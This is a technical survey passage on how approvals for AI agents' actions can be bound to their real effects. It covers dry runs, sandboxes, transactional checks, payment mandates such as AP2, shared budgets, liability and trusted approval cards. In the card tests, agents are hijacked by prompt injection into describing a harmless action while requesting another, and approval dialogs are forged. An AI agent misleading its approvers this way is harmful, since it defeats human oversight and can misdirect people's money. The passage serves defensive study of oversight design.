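Pinning fixes what an action depends on, such as program versions, scripts and settings. In Zhang, Xia and colleagues' design, the approval covers digests of the relevant source files, the identity of the programs and a snapshot of the starting state. If any of these differs at execution, the server has to request a new decision. A hook added after the approval would therefore block the commit.

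Pinning would not have helped in Wang's argument scenario, because the hook was already there when the developer approved the command, and the server would have run the same hook. Someone has to work out what the hook will do before the developer approves the command. Wang identifies this as the missing step but did not build or test it.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues tried a limited form of this with a program that reads project files before execution, predicts which of the six kinds of effect will occur, and adds the prediction to the approval record. In a test on 17 workflows from projects they had not used to develop the program, records based on the command alone omitted 10 effects, and records with the predictions omitted three.

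The improvement came with many more requests for approval. The policy that used the predictions asked for an extra decision in 17 of 18 planned cases. In nine of the 17 that ran, no kind of effect occurred beyond those already clear from the command. The six kinds of effect are also very broad, so a prediction that `git commit` will write files would be correct whether or not the commit included the developer's notes.

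### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits the files, network connections and other resources that a program can use. It works even when nobody can predict what a command will do. In a sandbox without network access, an agent could not upload the developer's notes to a website, but it could still commit them, because they are in a project the agent needs to edit.

Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which the sandbox was a poor fit for the work. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate builds and tests but let agents delete any writable project file. Several products offer to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, and frequent offers lead some users to turn the sandbox off. A company can reduce this problem by giving the agent a separate copy of everything its usual tasks require. The sandbox then limits how far damage can spread, but the company still needs another way to check changes made inside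 the sandbox.

### Dry runs and approval of the computed effect

A dry run computes what an action would change without making the change. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* (2026) proposes that the person approve this computed effect. The proposal is meant to address a time-of-check to time-of-use error that the paper calls stale consent. In this error, the call stays the same but its effect changes after approval because a name comes to refer to something else, a search finds more records, or a default setting changes.

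Suppose a shop assistant approves refunds for "all orders in the returns queue" when the queue contains three orders. By the time the agent acts, it contains five. The paper's system, EffectGuard, would handle the refunds as follows:

1. It performs a dry run and finds the three orders and their refund amounts.
2. The assistant approves this list.
3. Immediately before execution, EffectGuard computes the effect again and requires it to fall within the approved one, so E_now ⊆ E_approved.

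If a fourth order has joined the queue, the last check fails. Santos-Grueiro also requires an approval to be valid at this point, but the comparison here covers the whole computed effect.

The paper tested EffectGuard on 1,377 proposals from language models in four simulated settings. When people's approvals covered only the tool, the session or the arguments, 7.8 per cent of proposals had an unsafe effect broader than the approved one, compared with none under EffectGuard. Locking the whole state at the time of approval also prevented unsafe effects but, unlike EffectGuard, blocked harmless actions. A simpler method resolved names and searches before the approval, as the payment server does with suppliers. It applied to only 49.0 per cent of cases and still failed when a default or the target of a reference could change.

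The result depends on dry runs predicting the effect correctly, which is easier in a simulation than with an outside company's service. The rule that a smaller effect is acceptable also does not suit every action. For example, if a person approves moving stock between two warehouses, the server should not remove it from one without adding it to the other.

### Keeping the run that the approver saw

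A dry run can also have different results from the real run, because the program may behave differently the second time. The server can avoid this by running the action once and holding back its changes until a decision is made to keep or discard them.

Wu and colleagues built a system of this kind, CAPER, for shell commands. CAPER takes a snapshot of a container, an isolated environment for running programs, and then runs the command in the container. It gives the approver a short report of the command's output, file changes, attempted network connections and any reads of passwords or keys. If the approver agrees, CAPER keeps the changed container. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

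CAPER's approver is a language model, so its decision is not evidence that a person agreed. On SABER, a set of coding tasks with possible harmful outcomes, harm occurred in 6.7 per cent of tasks with CAPER, compared with at least 14.8 per cent with six other systems. Wu and colleagues also made a test that paired each dangerous task with a harmless twin that had the same request and command. Harm occurred in 7.8 per cent of the dangerous tasks with CAPER, compared with at least 35.3 per cent with the other systems. CAPER blocked only 1.0 per cent of the harmless twins, while systems that judged the text tended to block both twins. Each system tried each task once, but the test is good evidence that seeing a command's effect matters, because the twins can't be told apart by their text.

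Zhong and colleagues' file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes until the user decides whether to accept them. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. YoloFS held the changes from the other three for the user to review.

Databases already have a suitable mechanism, because a transaction can stay open while other software inspects its changes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, use this in a system called EffectMatch. In their example, an application approves changing an invoice's status from "pending" to "paid". The database also has a trigger, a rule that makes a further change automatically, and it adds a notification that nobody approved. If A is the approved set of changes and E the actual set, then:

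E = A + {new notification}

EffectMatch commits the transaction only if E = A. Unlike EffectGuard, it also rejects transactions with missing changes, so it would catch the half-finished move of stock. If it cannot confirm that it has seen every change, it does not treat the result as a match.

In tests on three public database tasks, the researchers used triggers to add, remove or alter changes without touching the submitted command. All 27 faulty runs passed a rule that checked the command, but EffectMatch rejected them all and accepted all nine runs without a fault. Someone must specify the correct result beforehand, which the researchers did by hand for these tasks. Specifying the result is practical for marking an invoice as paid, but much harder for a request such as "fix the failing tests".

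None of these systems can hold an ordinary bank transfer in an open transaction and reverse it after inspection. CAPER turns off outside network access for this reason. When EffectMatch cannot roll back a service, it limits the request before sending it and compares the result afterwards, which may reveal an error but does not recover the money. For invoice 731, the payment server can hold its own ledger changes in a transaction and check them. The bank transfer instead needs tightly restricted fields and, if the bank offers one, a quote for the fee and the amount that will arrive. The employee should approve the quote as part of the payment, and the server should ask for approval again if the bank changes it.

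## Approvals given before the exact action is known

European payment law already requires an exact approval for many online payments. Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389 ties each payment code to one amount and one payee.

An exact approval requires the payer to be present and the payment details to exist already. Often neither is true when someone gives an agent its task. A person might ask an agent to buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below USD 100, without knowing when that will happen. An accounts department might want to approve a month of routine invoices at once, partly because people who receive dozens of requests a day may stop reading them.

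Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, describes an agent that needs approval for every purchase as little more than a faster checkout button in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, still requires approval for every purchase. Wagman expects this requirement to disappear and thinks it should. Users would then consent in advance to a class of payments within stated limits. Payment systems call this advance approval a mandate.

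### What the server can still check

With an advance approval, the server has no payment to store yet. It stores the limits, and the model supplies the parameters afterwards. In the server's code, a test against limits replaces the comparison of digests:

```
exact approval:    require digest(p.intent) == p.record.intent_sha256
advance approval:  require within_limits(new_intent, record.limits)
```

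An advance approval permits every payment x in a set such as this one:

A = {x : payee(x) ∈ P, amount(x) ≤ m, start ≤ date(x) ≤ end}

Here P is the list of approved payees and m is the maximum amount of a single payment. An attacker who controls the agent can choose any payment in the set, including the most harmful one. If m is EUR 5,000, twenty payments could cost the company EUR 100,000 without breaking any limit, so a well-designed mandate also caps the total.

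Software can check some of the usual limits more easily than others:

| Limit | Example | What software can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | Suppliers S-204 and S-310 | Whether the payee's identifier is on the list | Whether a new supplier is "reputable" |
| Amount per payment | At most EUR 5,000 | The amount of this payment | Whether the price is fair |
| Total | At most EUR 20,000 | The sum of all payments, if the server has a complete record | Whether the budget is going on the right things |
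| Period | October 2026 | The date on the server's own clock | Whether now is a good time to buy |
| Purpose | Supplies for the office move | Product codes or categories | Whether the office needs the goods |

Purpose is the hardest to check. An example in the documentation of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a request for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than USD 1,000. Software can check the price, but it can't check "near" until someone translates the word into seat numbers. A purpose declared by the model would be as unreliable as the declared intent in AgentCap.

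### AP2, mandate by mandate

AP2 turns limits like these into signed documents that shops and payment companies can check. Its current version is 0.2. According to the documentation for FARIGATE, a gateway that checks such payments, press coverage of version 0.1 described "Intent", "Cart" and "Payment" mandates, so older articles may not match the current design.

The core specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines five roles:

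- the shopping agent, which finds products and assembles the purchase;
- the merchant;
- the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which supplies the means of payment;
- the merchant's payment processor;
- the trusted surface, the screen on which the user gives consent.

The trusted surface must not use a language model. The other roles may, but ordinary code must carry out every check. AP2 sets these rules because it assumes nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, so it treats every model as a potential attacker.

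A purchase involves two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider and the payment processor. Each can be "closed", meaning it names one finished purchase, or "open", meaning it contains limits.

| Mandate | Who signs | What the signature fixes | What the agent still chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
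| Closed Checkout, user present | User or agent's provider | The merchant's exact basket | Nothing |
| Closed Payment, user present | User or agent's provider | Payee, amount, means of payment and basket | Nothing |
| Open Checkout, user absent | User or agent's provider | Permitted merchants, acceptable items and quantities | A merchant and items from those lists |
| Open Payment, user absent | User or agent's provider | Permitted payees, means of payment, amounts and dates | An amount, a time and a card within those limits |
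| Closed Checkout and Payment, user absent | Agent | One basket and one payment | Nothing |

When the user is present, the merchant first signs the basket, and both closed mandates contain its digest, so an attacker can't use the payment approval for a different basket. When the user is absent, the open mandates contain the agent's public key, which binds them to the agent, as with Subramanian and Sengupta's tokens. The agent later signs the closed mandates with the matching private key and presents them alongside the open ones.

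The documentation includes a sample purchase of women's trainers. The open Checkout Mandate specifies the shoe, size, quantity and one shop. The open Payment Mandate allows up to USD 200, both mandates last an hour, and the agent buys the shoes for USD 199. The merchant's basket includes 30-day returns, but neither open mandate covers returns, so the agent could also have accepted a sale without them.

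AP2 lets developers define new types of limit, for example on return terms, but requires each one to have a name, a data format and an evaluation algorithm. This excludes limits that nobody can express as a procedure, such as "a sensible choice".

Even a simple shopping list needs some care. Suppose the user wants two items, the first either red or blue and the second red, and the basket contains one of each colour. A program that matches the red item to the first entry will find that the blue one doesn't fit the second, and will wrongly reject the basket. AP2 suggests treating the problem as a maximum flow, a standard method that finds the largest possible number of matches. The basket passes only if:

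matched items = items requested = items in the basket

Here the method matches blue to the first entry and red to the second, so all three numbers are 2. If the merchant adds an accessory, the basket contains three items and fails the check.

The merchant checks the items and the credential provider checks the payment limits. This keeps the shopping list from the credential provider, but it leaves the merchant checking its own sale. A dishonest merchant could ignore the list, and the credential provider might not notice if the payee and amount were acceptable. The user could then use the signed mandate in a dispute, but only after the payment had been made.

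If a checking program doesn't recognise a limit in an advance approval, it has to treat the limit as failed. The merchant can then return an error that brings the user back to approve the exact purchase, provided that the merchant and the agent both support this.

### Verifiable Intent and the FIDO Alliance

Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys. Google says in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it did this to keep the protocol independent of any one platform. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, FIDO announced its work on agents on 28 April 2026, and Mastercard contributed a second design, Verifiable Intent.

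An article published by the FIDO Alliance describes Verifiable Intent as a tamper-resistant record that links the consumer's verified identity, the consumer's instructions to the agent, and the resulting transaction. Before the agent can complete a purchase, the consumer must use a biometric check, such as a fingerprint, to confirm the intent to pay.

Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, presents the two designs as complementary. He says AP2 standardises how people define and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises how others represent and verify that consent as evidence. The two overlap in practice, because AP2 0.2 has its own signed formats, receipts and rules for checking evidence in a dispute. A merchant that adopted both could end up storing two records of the same consent.

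FIDO has split the work between two groups. According to the FIDO Alliance, one group deals with how users delegate actions to agents and how to tell a user's actions from an agent's. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired it at launch. The other group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is writing specifications for payments. In its announcement, the alliance said only that work had begun and that it would report on progress, so the contributions are starting points for a standard.

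### A budget shared by two servers

A server can check a limit on a single payment from that payment alone, but to check a limit on total spending it also has to know about every earlier payment. AP2's *Payment Mandate* requires the checker to add each approved amount to a running total, but it does not make any one party responsible for keeping that total.

Suppose a company gives its agent a signed budget of EUR 5,000 for October and runs two payment servers, each with its own record of spending:

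| Time | Server 1 | Server 2 | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Reads EUR 5,000 remaining | Reads EUR 5,000 remaining | EUR 0 |
| 10:00:01 | Pays EUR 3,000 | Pays EUR 3,000 | EUR 6,000 |

Both servers verify the signature and correctly find that 3,000 is less than 5,000, but the company still spends EUR 1,000 too much. With ten such servers it could spend EUR 50,000, because each would allow the full EUR 5,000 budget.

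AP2 tries to prevent one form of this problem by forbidding the agent to use an open mandate for a second purchase until it receives a receipt rejecting the first. Credential providers and payment networks may refuse overlapping purchases, but they don't have to. The security rules assign the duty to wait for the receipt to the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, which is the model. The protocol's implementation advice is to have ordinary code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it, which is safer.

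*Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) describes a way to enforce the total. It is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, not a standard, and it expires on 13 March 2027. The method combines a signed receipt, which states the limits, with a database that all the servers share. Schrock writes that without the database, the receipt is only "replayable budget metadata".

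The database calculates what remains as follows:

remaining = total − consumed − reserved

A server has to reserve money before it can pay. Simplified, the procedure looks like this:

```
reserve(budget, payment_id, amount):
    in one database transaction:
        b = load(budget)
        require b is registered, unexpired and not revoked
        require payment_id is new
        require 0 < amount <= b.total - b.consumed - b.reserved
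        b.reserved = b.reserved + amount
        save(b, payment_id, amount)

begin_payment(budget, payment_id):
    in one database transaction:
        b = load(budget)
        require the reservation is valid and b is not revoked
        b.reserved = b.reserved - amount
        b.consumed = b.consumed + amount
        mark payment_id as begun
    send the payment
```

Because each reservation is a single transaction, the database handles one request first if both servers ask for EUR 3,000 at the same moment:

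| Step | Reserved | Consumed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | EUR 0 | EUR 0 | EUR 5,000 |
| Server 1 reserves EUR 3,000 | EUR 3,000 | EUR 0 | EUR 2,000 |
| Server 2 asks for EUR 3,000, and the database refuses | EUR 3,000 | EUR 0 | EUR 2,000 |
| Server 1 begins its payment | EUR 0 | EUR 3,000 | EUR 2,000 |

If server 1 crashes and the database shows that the payment never began, the company can release the EUR 3,000. If the payment may have gone out, the amount stays charged to the budget.

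The drawback is that every server has to reach the same database before it can pay. A company with two servers could avoid this by giving each its own budget of EUR 2,500, but then neither could pay a EUR 3,000 invoice, even with EUR 5,000 unspent in total. Schrock allows separate databases only if the company restricts the mandate to one server or states that the limit applies to each server separately.

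The servers must also interpret amounts the same way. Schrock writes USD 2,500.00 as an amount of 250000 with a scale of 2, meaning two decimal places. In AP2, the limit on a single payment is a whole number of cents, but the example beside that rule is "100.50", and the budget example is "1000.00" with no unit stated. A program that read a budget of 100000 cents as dollars would allow 100 times the intended amount.

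Delegation can lead to overspending in the same way, since two sub-agents could each receive EUR 3,000 from a budget of EUR 5,000. Schrock's scheme deducts each sub-agent's share from the budget before the sub-agent can spend it. After giving the first sub-agent EUR 3,000, the main agent can pass on at most EUR 2,000. The receipt also states whether revoking the main agent's budget stops the sub-agents, because otherwise the first sub-agent could keep spending its share after the revocation.

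A sub-agent's purpose has to be no broader than the main agent's, but software may be unable to check this. In one of Schrock's examples, the two purposes are "research" and "marketing", and the rules do not define either as narrower than the other. The server has to refuse the delegation, because guessing could permit more than the user approved.

### Who bears the loss

A server can enforce every limit and still pay for something the user doesn't want. Wagman gives the example of a family that asks an agent to plan a holiday for USD 5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer without checked bags from the airline's agent. The family authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

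Under US law, the result depends partly on how the agent paid. A legal commentary published by Mondaq sets out the main rules:

| Payment | Rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| From a consumer's bank account | Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E | The law presumes that the consumer authorised the transfer if they gave the agent their credentials, even if the agent did something they did not intend |
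| By consumer credit card | Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z | The agent's apparent authority may be enough, but the consumer can dispute goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed |
| By a company, or by wire transfer | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | The customer bears the loss if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith |

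For a US company, a payment like the one for invoice 731 would fall under the last rule. If the agent paid the wrong supplier within its limits and the bank followed the agreed procedure, the company would probably have no claim against the bank. It would have to recover the money from the supplier or from whoever provided the agent.

Card users have more protection, and when they win a dispute the merchant usually bears the loss. This puts honest merchants at risk, because a customer who simply dislikes what the agent chose has a reason to claim the goods weren't as agreed.

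These rules mainly settle disputes with banks and card issuers. According to Mondaq, they do not settle disputes between a user and the agent's provider, so courts will have to look at the facts of each case. Its example is a flight that meets every condition the user gave but leaves one hour to clear customs, collect the bags and check them in again. The user could argue that a usable connection was an unstated condition, and the provider could reply that the ticket matched the request.

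The card networks' rules don't resolve this. Visa requires providers of agent payments to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match them and keep records. A provider that complies will probably avoid fines from the network, but its customers can still claim that the agent exceeded its authority. Article 5 of the European regulation doesn't resolve it either, because it covers only whether the code matches the payment, and the code would match even if the flight was useless.

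### Evidence of consent and the quality of the choice

The best argument for mandates is that they narrow these disputes. If the open mandate allowed USD 200 and the agent paid USD 250, an investigator can see that the payment was outside the limits without reconstructing a conversation. Under AP2, the investigator recomputes the digest of the merchant's basket, checks that both mandates refer to it, and matches each receipt to its mandate. Mondaq likewise advises providers to keep a retrievable record of what the consumer reviewed and authorised, because a voice prompt or a ticked box is not enough.

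The strength of the evidence depends on who signed. AP2 lets the user sign with a credential from an outside issuer, or lets the agent's provider sign with its own key after obtaining the user's consent. The second method is simpler for users, but, like an approval server's own signature, it can't settle a dispute between the user and the party that signed. A signature made with the user's own credential is stronger evidence in such a dispute, though it also depends on the screen having shown the limits correctly.

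Wagman accepts that signed mandates are necessary but argues that permission to spend does not include permission to judge. A signature can prove that a family allowed USD 5,000 for a holiday, but not that the agent interpreted their wishes correctly. Wagman therefore wants mandates to include priorities, acceptable compromises and conditions under which the agent should ask again, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me".

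Software can enforce some of these conditions. If the airline's offer has a field for refunds, a refund condition is as easy to enforce as a price limit. A minimum connection time would have excluded the bad flight. But someone has to think of each condition first, and Mondaq points out that no one can specify every contingency. More detailed limits also take longer to write and read, which reduces the convenience that made advance approval attractive.

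Wagman proposes deciding in advance who pays for failures that no limit was designed to prevent, for example by assigning the loss to the party that could have prevented it most cheaply. When the card industry moved to chip cards, it similarly made whichever party had not adopted the technology bear certain counterfeit losses. Wagman doubts that the companies now writing the payment standards will agree on such a rule by themselves, because each would prefer the loss to fall on another.

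A mandate also doesn't show why the agent chose one product over another. OpenAI takes no share of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch, but Wagman warns that a provider could later charge merchants fees or sell them placement. An agent might then book a hotel because the hotel had paid to appear first. If the price and dates were within the family's limits, the mandate would pass the same checks as one for a hotel the agent had chosen on its merits.

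## Who writes what the approver sees

Exact approvals and mandates both depend on what the screen showed when the person agreed. A signature covers the data the server stored, but the person decides from a description of that data, and the description can be wrong or incomplete.

Suppose the payment tool takes the account number from the model, and the model has copied account B from an email. The server stores the payment with account B, and the approval screen shows the model's summary: "Pay invoice 731, EUR 4,180.00". Employee-17 recognises the invoice and the amount, and approves. At execution the MAC is valid, the digest matches and the approval has not expired, so the server sends the money to account B. These checks compare the stored payment with the approval record, and none of them covers the summary that employee-17 read. Nothing in the summary is false, and a model could leave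 out the account simply because summaries are short.

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, express the gap in symbols for agents that use a web browser. Let θ(a) be the true parameters of an action a, and σ the description that the user sees. In many current dialogs,

σ = f(ℓ, m)

where ℓ is a label from the web page and m is text from the model. The true parameters don't appear on the right-hand side, so σ can stay the same while θ(a) changes. A reliable dialog would instead compute

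σ = g(θ(a), I)

from the true parameters and I, the instruction that the user typed.

If the agent writes the approval card, a stronger signature does not ensure that the person approved the action that runs. Kodathala and colleagues modelled a version of their approval gateway in which the agent writes the card but the person's phone still signs the digest of the stored call. Using the protocol checker Tamarin, they confirmed that the phone had signed exactly the action that ran. They also found that the action could run without the person's approval, because the person had approved the agent's text. According to Weng's *What You Approve Is What Executes* (2026), security researchers have shown that attackers can forge approval dialogs narrated by an agent.

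### What you see is what you sign

Electronic documents raised the same problem long before agents did. Peter Landrock and his colleague Torben Pedersen coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" in 1998, according to *What is WYSIWYS?*, a page by Cryptomathic, the signature software company Landrock founded. The principle is that a signature should cover what the screen showed the signer.

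When Alice signs a file, her signature lets Bob check that he has the same file, but not that he sees the same page when he opens it. In *Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents*, Kain, Smith and Asokan (2002) found that the visible contents of several popular document formats could change while the signature remained valid. Austrian law had already addressed this by permitting only formats with a published specification that rules out "dynamic changes" or "invisibilities".

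Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, object that the phrase is "intrinsically wrong", because nobody sees the bits that they sign. A signer sees one of many possible representations of them. Lioy and colleagues therefore propose a requirement that compares two representations:

F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

F_S is everything the signer's computer does to turn the document into a picture, F_V is what a later verifier's computer does, and ≡ means the two pictures have the same meaning. The equation has to hold for any verifier, at any later time and on any computer. For invoice 731, the card employee-17 saw must mean the same as the one an auditor sees next year. Saving the version of the display program with the approval record would help, because the auditor could then redraw the original card.

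The signer's computer is another weak point. Josang and Alfayyadh (2008), in *Robust WYSIWYS*, argue that signing on a general-purpose computer is untrustworthy in principle, because it is extremely difficult to establish that nobody has tampered with the machine. The method they proposed worked directly only for plain text in basic Latin characters.

Many systems still ask people to sign data that they can't read. The thesis *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture* describes how online services give the signer's card a digest to sign without securely displaying the document on the signer's device. This is convenient, but signers can't detect when a service substitutes a different document.

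Hardware wallet makers took the principle furthest. A hardware wallet is a small device that holds the keys to someone's cryptocurrency and has its own screen. According to Ledger's *Clear Signing overview*, the screen on its devices shows what a transaction does, who receives what, and how much. When a wallet can't decode a transaction, the user has to approve unreadable data, a practice the industry calls blind signing.

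A wallet needs instructions for turning each kind of transaction into words, and Ethereum's *ERC-7730* is a standard for the files that contain them. The wallet combines a reviewed file with the raw data it is about to sign, so the amounts and recipients on the screen come from the transaction itself. In May 2026 Ledger announced in *The Evolution of Clear Signing* that it was handing control of the standard to the Ethereum Foundation. OneKey's *Ethereum Foundation's Clear Signing Standard Aims to End Blind Signing Risk* warns that an incorrect file can mislead users.

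In 2025, attackers stole about USD 1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit after approvers relied on a web page, which is less trustworthy than a hardware device's screen. According to NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, at least three people had to approve each transaction. The page showed them what looked like a routine internal transfer, but approving it gave the attackers control of a wallet. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers did not check the full details on their hardware device. Requiring several approvers did not prevent the theft because they all appear to have relied on the same false description.

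### Consent Integrity

Weng, a researcher at Bournemouth University, applies the principle to agents and calls the resulting property Consent Integrity. Let A be an action with serious consequences and R(A) the description that the person sees. A system has Consent Integrity if every such action meets four conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | For invoice 731 |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful rendering | A trusted program outside the agent computes R(A) from the action itself | The server builds the description from the stored intent and ignores the model's summary |
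| Faithfulness | R(A) contains every fact about A that matters for security | The description includes the account |
| Trusted path | The agent cannot draw on the display, cover it or answer in the person's place | Employee-17 answers on a page that the agent cannot open |
| Binding to execution | No other action A′ ≠ A runs under the consent given for R(A) | The server executes the stored copy |

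A server that executes stored parameters under a signed approval record already meets the last condition. A trusted display meets the conditions on truthful rendering and the trusted path. It is a screen or channel that shows the action from the server's own data, and the agent can't write to it or answer it.

Weng gives two reasons why agents are harder to handle than hardware wallets. First, the attacker may control the program that describes the agent's action, whereas a wallet produces its own description even if the attacker controls the computer that prepares the transaction. Second, the data is harder to interpret, because an agent's action may be a shell command whose meaning depends on several other programs, while a wallet can turn a transaction into words with little decoding.

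No program can work out the effects of every possible command, so no system can fully meet the faithfulness condition. Weng therefore proposes a weaker guarantee, defined relative to D, the program that decodes actions. The display must show every relevant fact that D can reliably extract. If D cannot classify an action, the display must mark it as uninspectable or high-risk. This is meant to rule out "silent approval bypasses", in which a dangerous action runs after approval although the display neither showed the danger nor marked the action as uninspectable or high-risk.

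The weaker guarantee has explicit limits, but its value depends heavily on D. An analyser that understood nothing could meet it by marking every command as uninspectable. The approver would then learn nothing from the display, so the useful measure is how much a real analyser can decode.

### The prototype and its trust list

Weng wrote a prototype analyser of about 500 lines of Python and tested it on two public collections of commands that other people had compiled. One documents ways to misuse ordinary Unix tools, and the other contains examples of their normal use.

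| Prototype's response | 1,330 commands that misuse ordinary tools | 28,798 normal commands |
|---|---|---|
| Warned of a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Marked as uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Passed without asking anyone | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The prototype keeps a trust list of tools that may run without a prompt if the analyser finds nothing wrong. All 133 misuse commands that passed silently used a tool on this list. Of the normal commands, 83.4 per cent were uninspectable purely because their tool was not on it. Adding a tool to the list saves the user many prompts but lets some misuse of that tool through, and removing one has the opposite effect. Weng concludes that analysing only the command allows a trade-off between prompts for normal commands and missed misuse, but can't eliminate both.

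Better decoding can help somewhat. When Weng extended the prototype to recognise more kinds of file access, silent passes fell from 15.0 to 10.0 per cent. Many of the remaining 133 may be minor, as 85 of them only wrote to temporary folders. To do much better, a system would have to observe what a program does as it runs. CAPER does this by trying a command in a container before asking for a decision.

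The 87.0 per cent figure probably overstates how often a working programmer would see the "uninspectable" label. The normal commands cover 6,503 tools, many of them obscure, and the collection gives a rarely used tool about as much weight as one that people use all day. Even so, the table is discouraging, because misuse commands were more likely than normal ones to pass without a prompt.

These results cover only the decoding. Weng assumed complete mediation and a trusted display without building either, and did not run the prototype with a live agent. The prototype refused all three attempts to swap an action after approval, but this mainly confirms that different commands have different digests. It also did well on 22 hostile cases written by Weng, who gives this result little weight because an earlier version had passed its own tests while missing common kinds of misuse.

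A typed payment tool avoids most of the trade-off because its analyser can distinguish a payment to account A from one to account B without a trust list.

### Two working cards

Two groups have built approval cards that take their contents from the action. Kodathala and colleagues, in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built theirs for tool calls that pass through their gateway, ASU, and Irshad and colleagues built theirs for an agent that operates a web browser.

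| | ASU | Verifiable Action Card |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the displayed fields | The tool call that the server has validated, resolved and stored | The button or link that the agent is about to click, and the form around it |
| Where the card appears | A page that the server sends directly to the person's phone | The browser's own window frame, which web pages cannot alter |
| What ties the card to the action | The phone signs a digest of the stored call, and the server executes that call | The browser compares the outgoing request with the approved values |
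| Fields that the comparison or digest covers | Every argument | Recipient and amount |

ASU's card lists the tool, the type of effect, every recipient or account, and all the arguments with their types. Kodathala and colleagues also require that two different actions never produce the same card:

if Δ₁ ≠ Δ₂, then R(Δ₁) ≠ R(Δ₂)

Here Δ is the stored description of a call. The summary "Pay invoice 731, EUR 4,180.00" breaks this rule because it could describe a payment to either account A or account B. An automated test checks that ASU's cards follow the rule.

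A passkey signature doesn't prove what was on the screen, so someone who took over the gateway could show the approver one payment and request a signature for another. ASU's guarantee therefore covers a hijacked agent but not a hijacked approval server.

The Verifiable Action Card can't use a stored copy in the same way, because the website's own form sends the payment. Just before the agent clicks, trusted code in the browser reads the form's destination, recipient, amount and any attached file, and shows these values next to the type of action. It then checks whether the recipient and amount appear in the user's instruction. The card displays a warning if either is missing, or if the agent is about to submit something when the user asked only for information.

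The page may change between the approval and the click, so the browser rereads the recipient and the amount as it sends the request, and cancels the request if either has changed. The check ignores spacing and capitalisation, and compares amounts by their digits. Any system that copies this rule should also compare the decimal point, because EUR 41.80 and EUR 4,180 contain the same digits.

### What the cards changed in tests

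Kodathala and colleagues replayed 609 attacks from AgentDojo in which the agent described a harmless action and requested a different one. They used simulated approvers with fixed rules:

| Simulated approver | Attacks that succeeded with the agent's own description | With ASU's card |
|---|---|---|
| Compares everything shown with the user's task | 54% | 3% |
| Believes the agent's text whenever it is on screen | 54% | 54% |

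ASU's card did not help the second approver because it includes a box for the agent's explanation, labelled as untrusted. Removing the box reduced successful attacks from 54 to 5 per cent. The remaining 3 per cent in the first row were actions that the company's policy allowed without approval.

A separate test used 15 current language models as approvers, since some products already let a model approve actions. The models caught 30 per cent of attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98 per cent when they saw the card. The explanation box made no significant difference for these models. They refused 16 per cent of harmless requests when they saw the card and none when they saw only the description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholder text for the contents of emails and files. Without those refusals, the rate was about 2 per cent.

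Irshad and colleagues tested their card on 24 web pages, 13 of them hostile, with five models and 293 trials in total. They compared it with no confirmation at all and with an ordinary dialog that takes its description from the page's own labels:

| Confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Ordinary dialog | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

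The small difference between the first two rows is the most useful result, because it suggests that an approval step adds little when the approver sees the wrong information. The simulated approver refused every action that the card marked as risky, so the zero shows that the software caught all the attacks in the test, but not that a person would have refused them. Only two of the five models were tested on the full set of pages.

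The card also blocked none of the legitimate tasks, but Irshad and colleagues had built those pages so that a correct check would not flag them. Each page either had no outside recipient or used details that the user had supplied. If employee-17 had written only "pay invoice 731", the card would have warned about the correct payment too, because the instruction contained no amount.

Neither group tested its card on people, so the percentages do not measure how often employees would notice a wrong account. The tests compare the information that different displays show, and they agree that an approver can catch a wrong account only if the account is on the screen. Even a correct card does not help if the model chose the wrong payment for reasons the card can't show, or if the approver has stopped reading.

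### Rules for building the display

For invoice 731, a card built from the stored intent could look like this:

```
PAY EUR 4,180.00

To account      A
Supplier        Example Supplies (S-204)
Account check   Matches our ledger, version 12
Invoice         731, not yet paid

Written by the agent, not checked:
"This invoice is due today."

[ Refuse ]    [ Approve ]
```

If the stored payment named account B, the third line of the table would read "Differs from our ledger, which has account A". The employee could then notice the problem without remembering the supplier's account number.

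Ordinary code should write everything on the card except the labelled quotation. The developer writes one template for each tool, and the server fills it with typed values from the stored intent. In ASU, names that the agent chose for its arguments appear only in a separate section, so the approver cannot mistake them for the card's own labels. If the intent contains a field that the template does not cover, the server should not show the card until a developer has added that field to the template.

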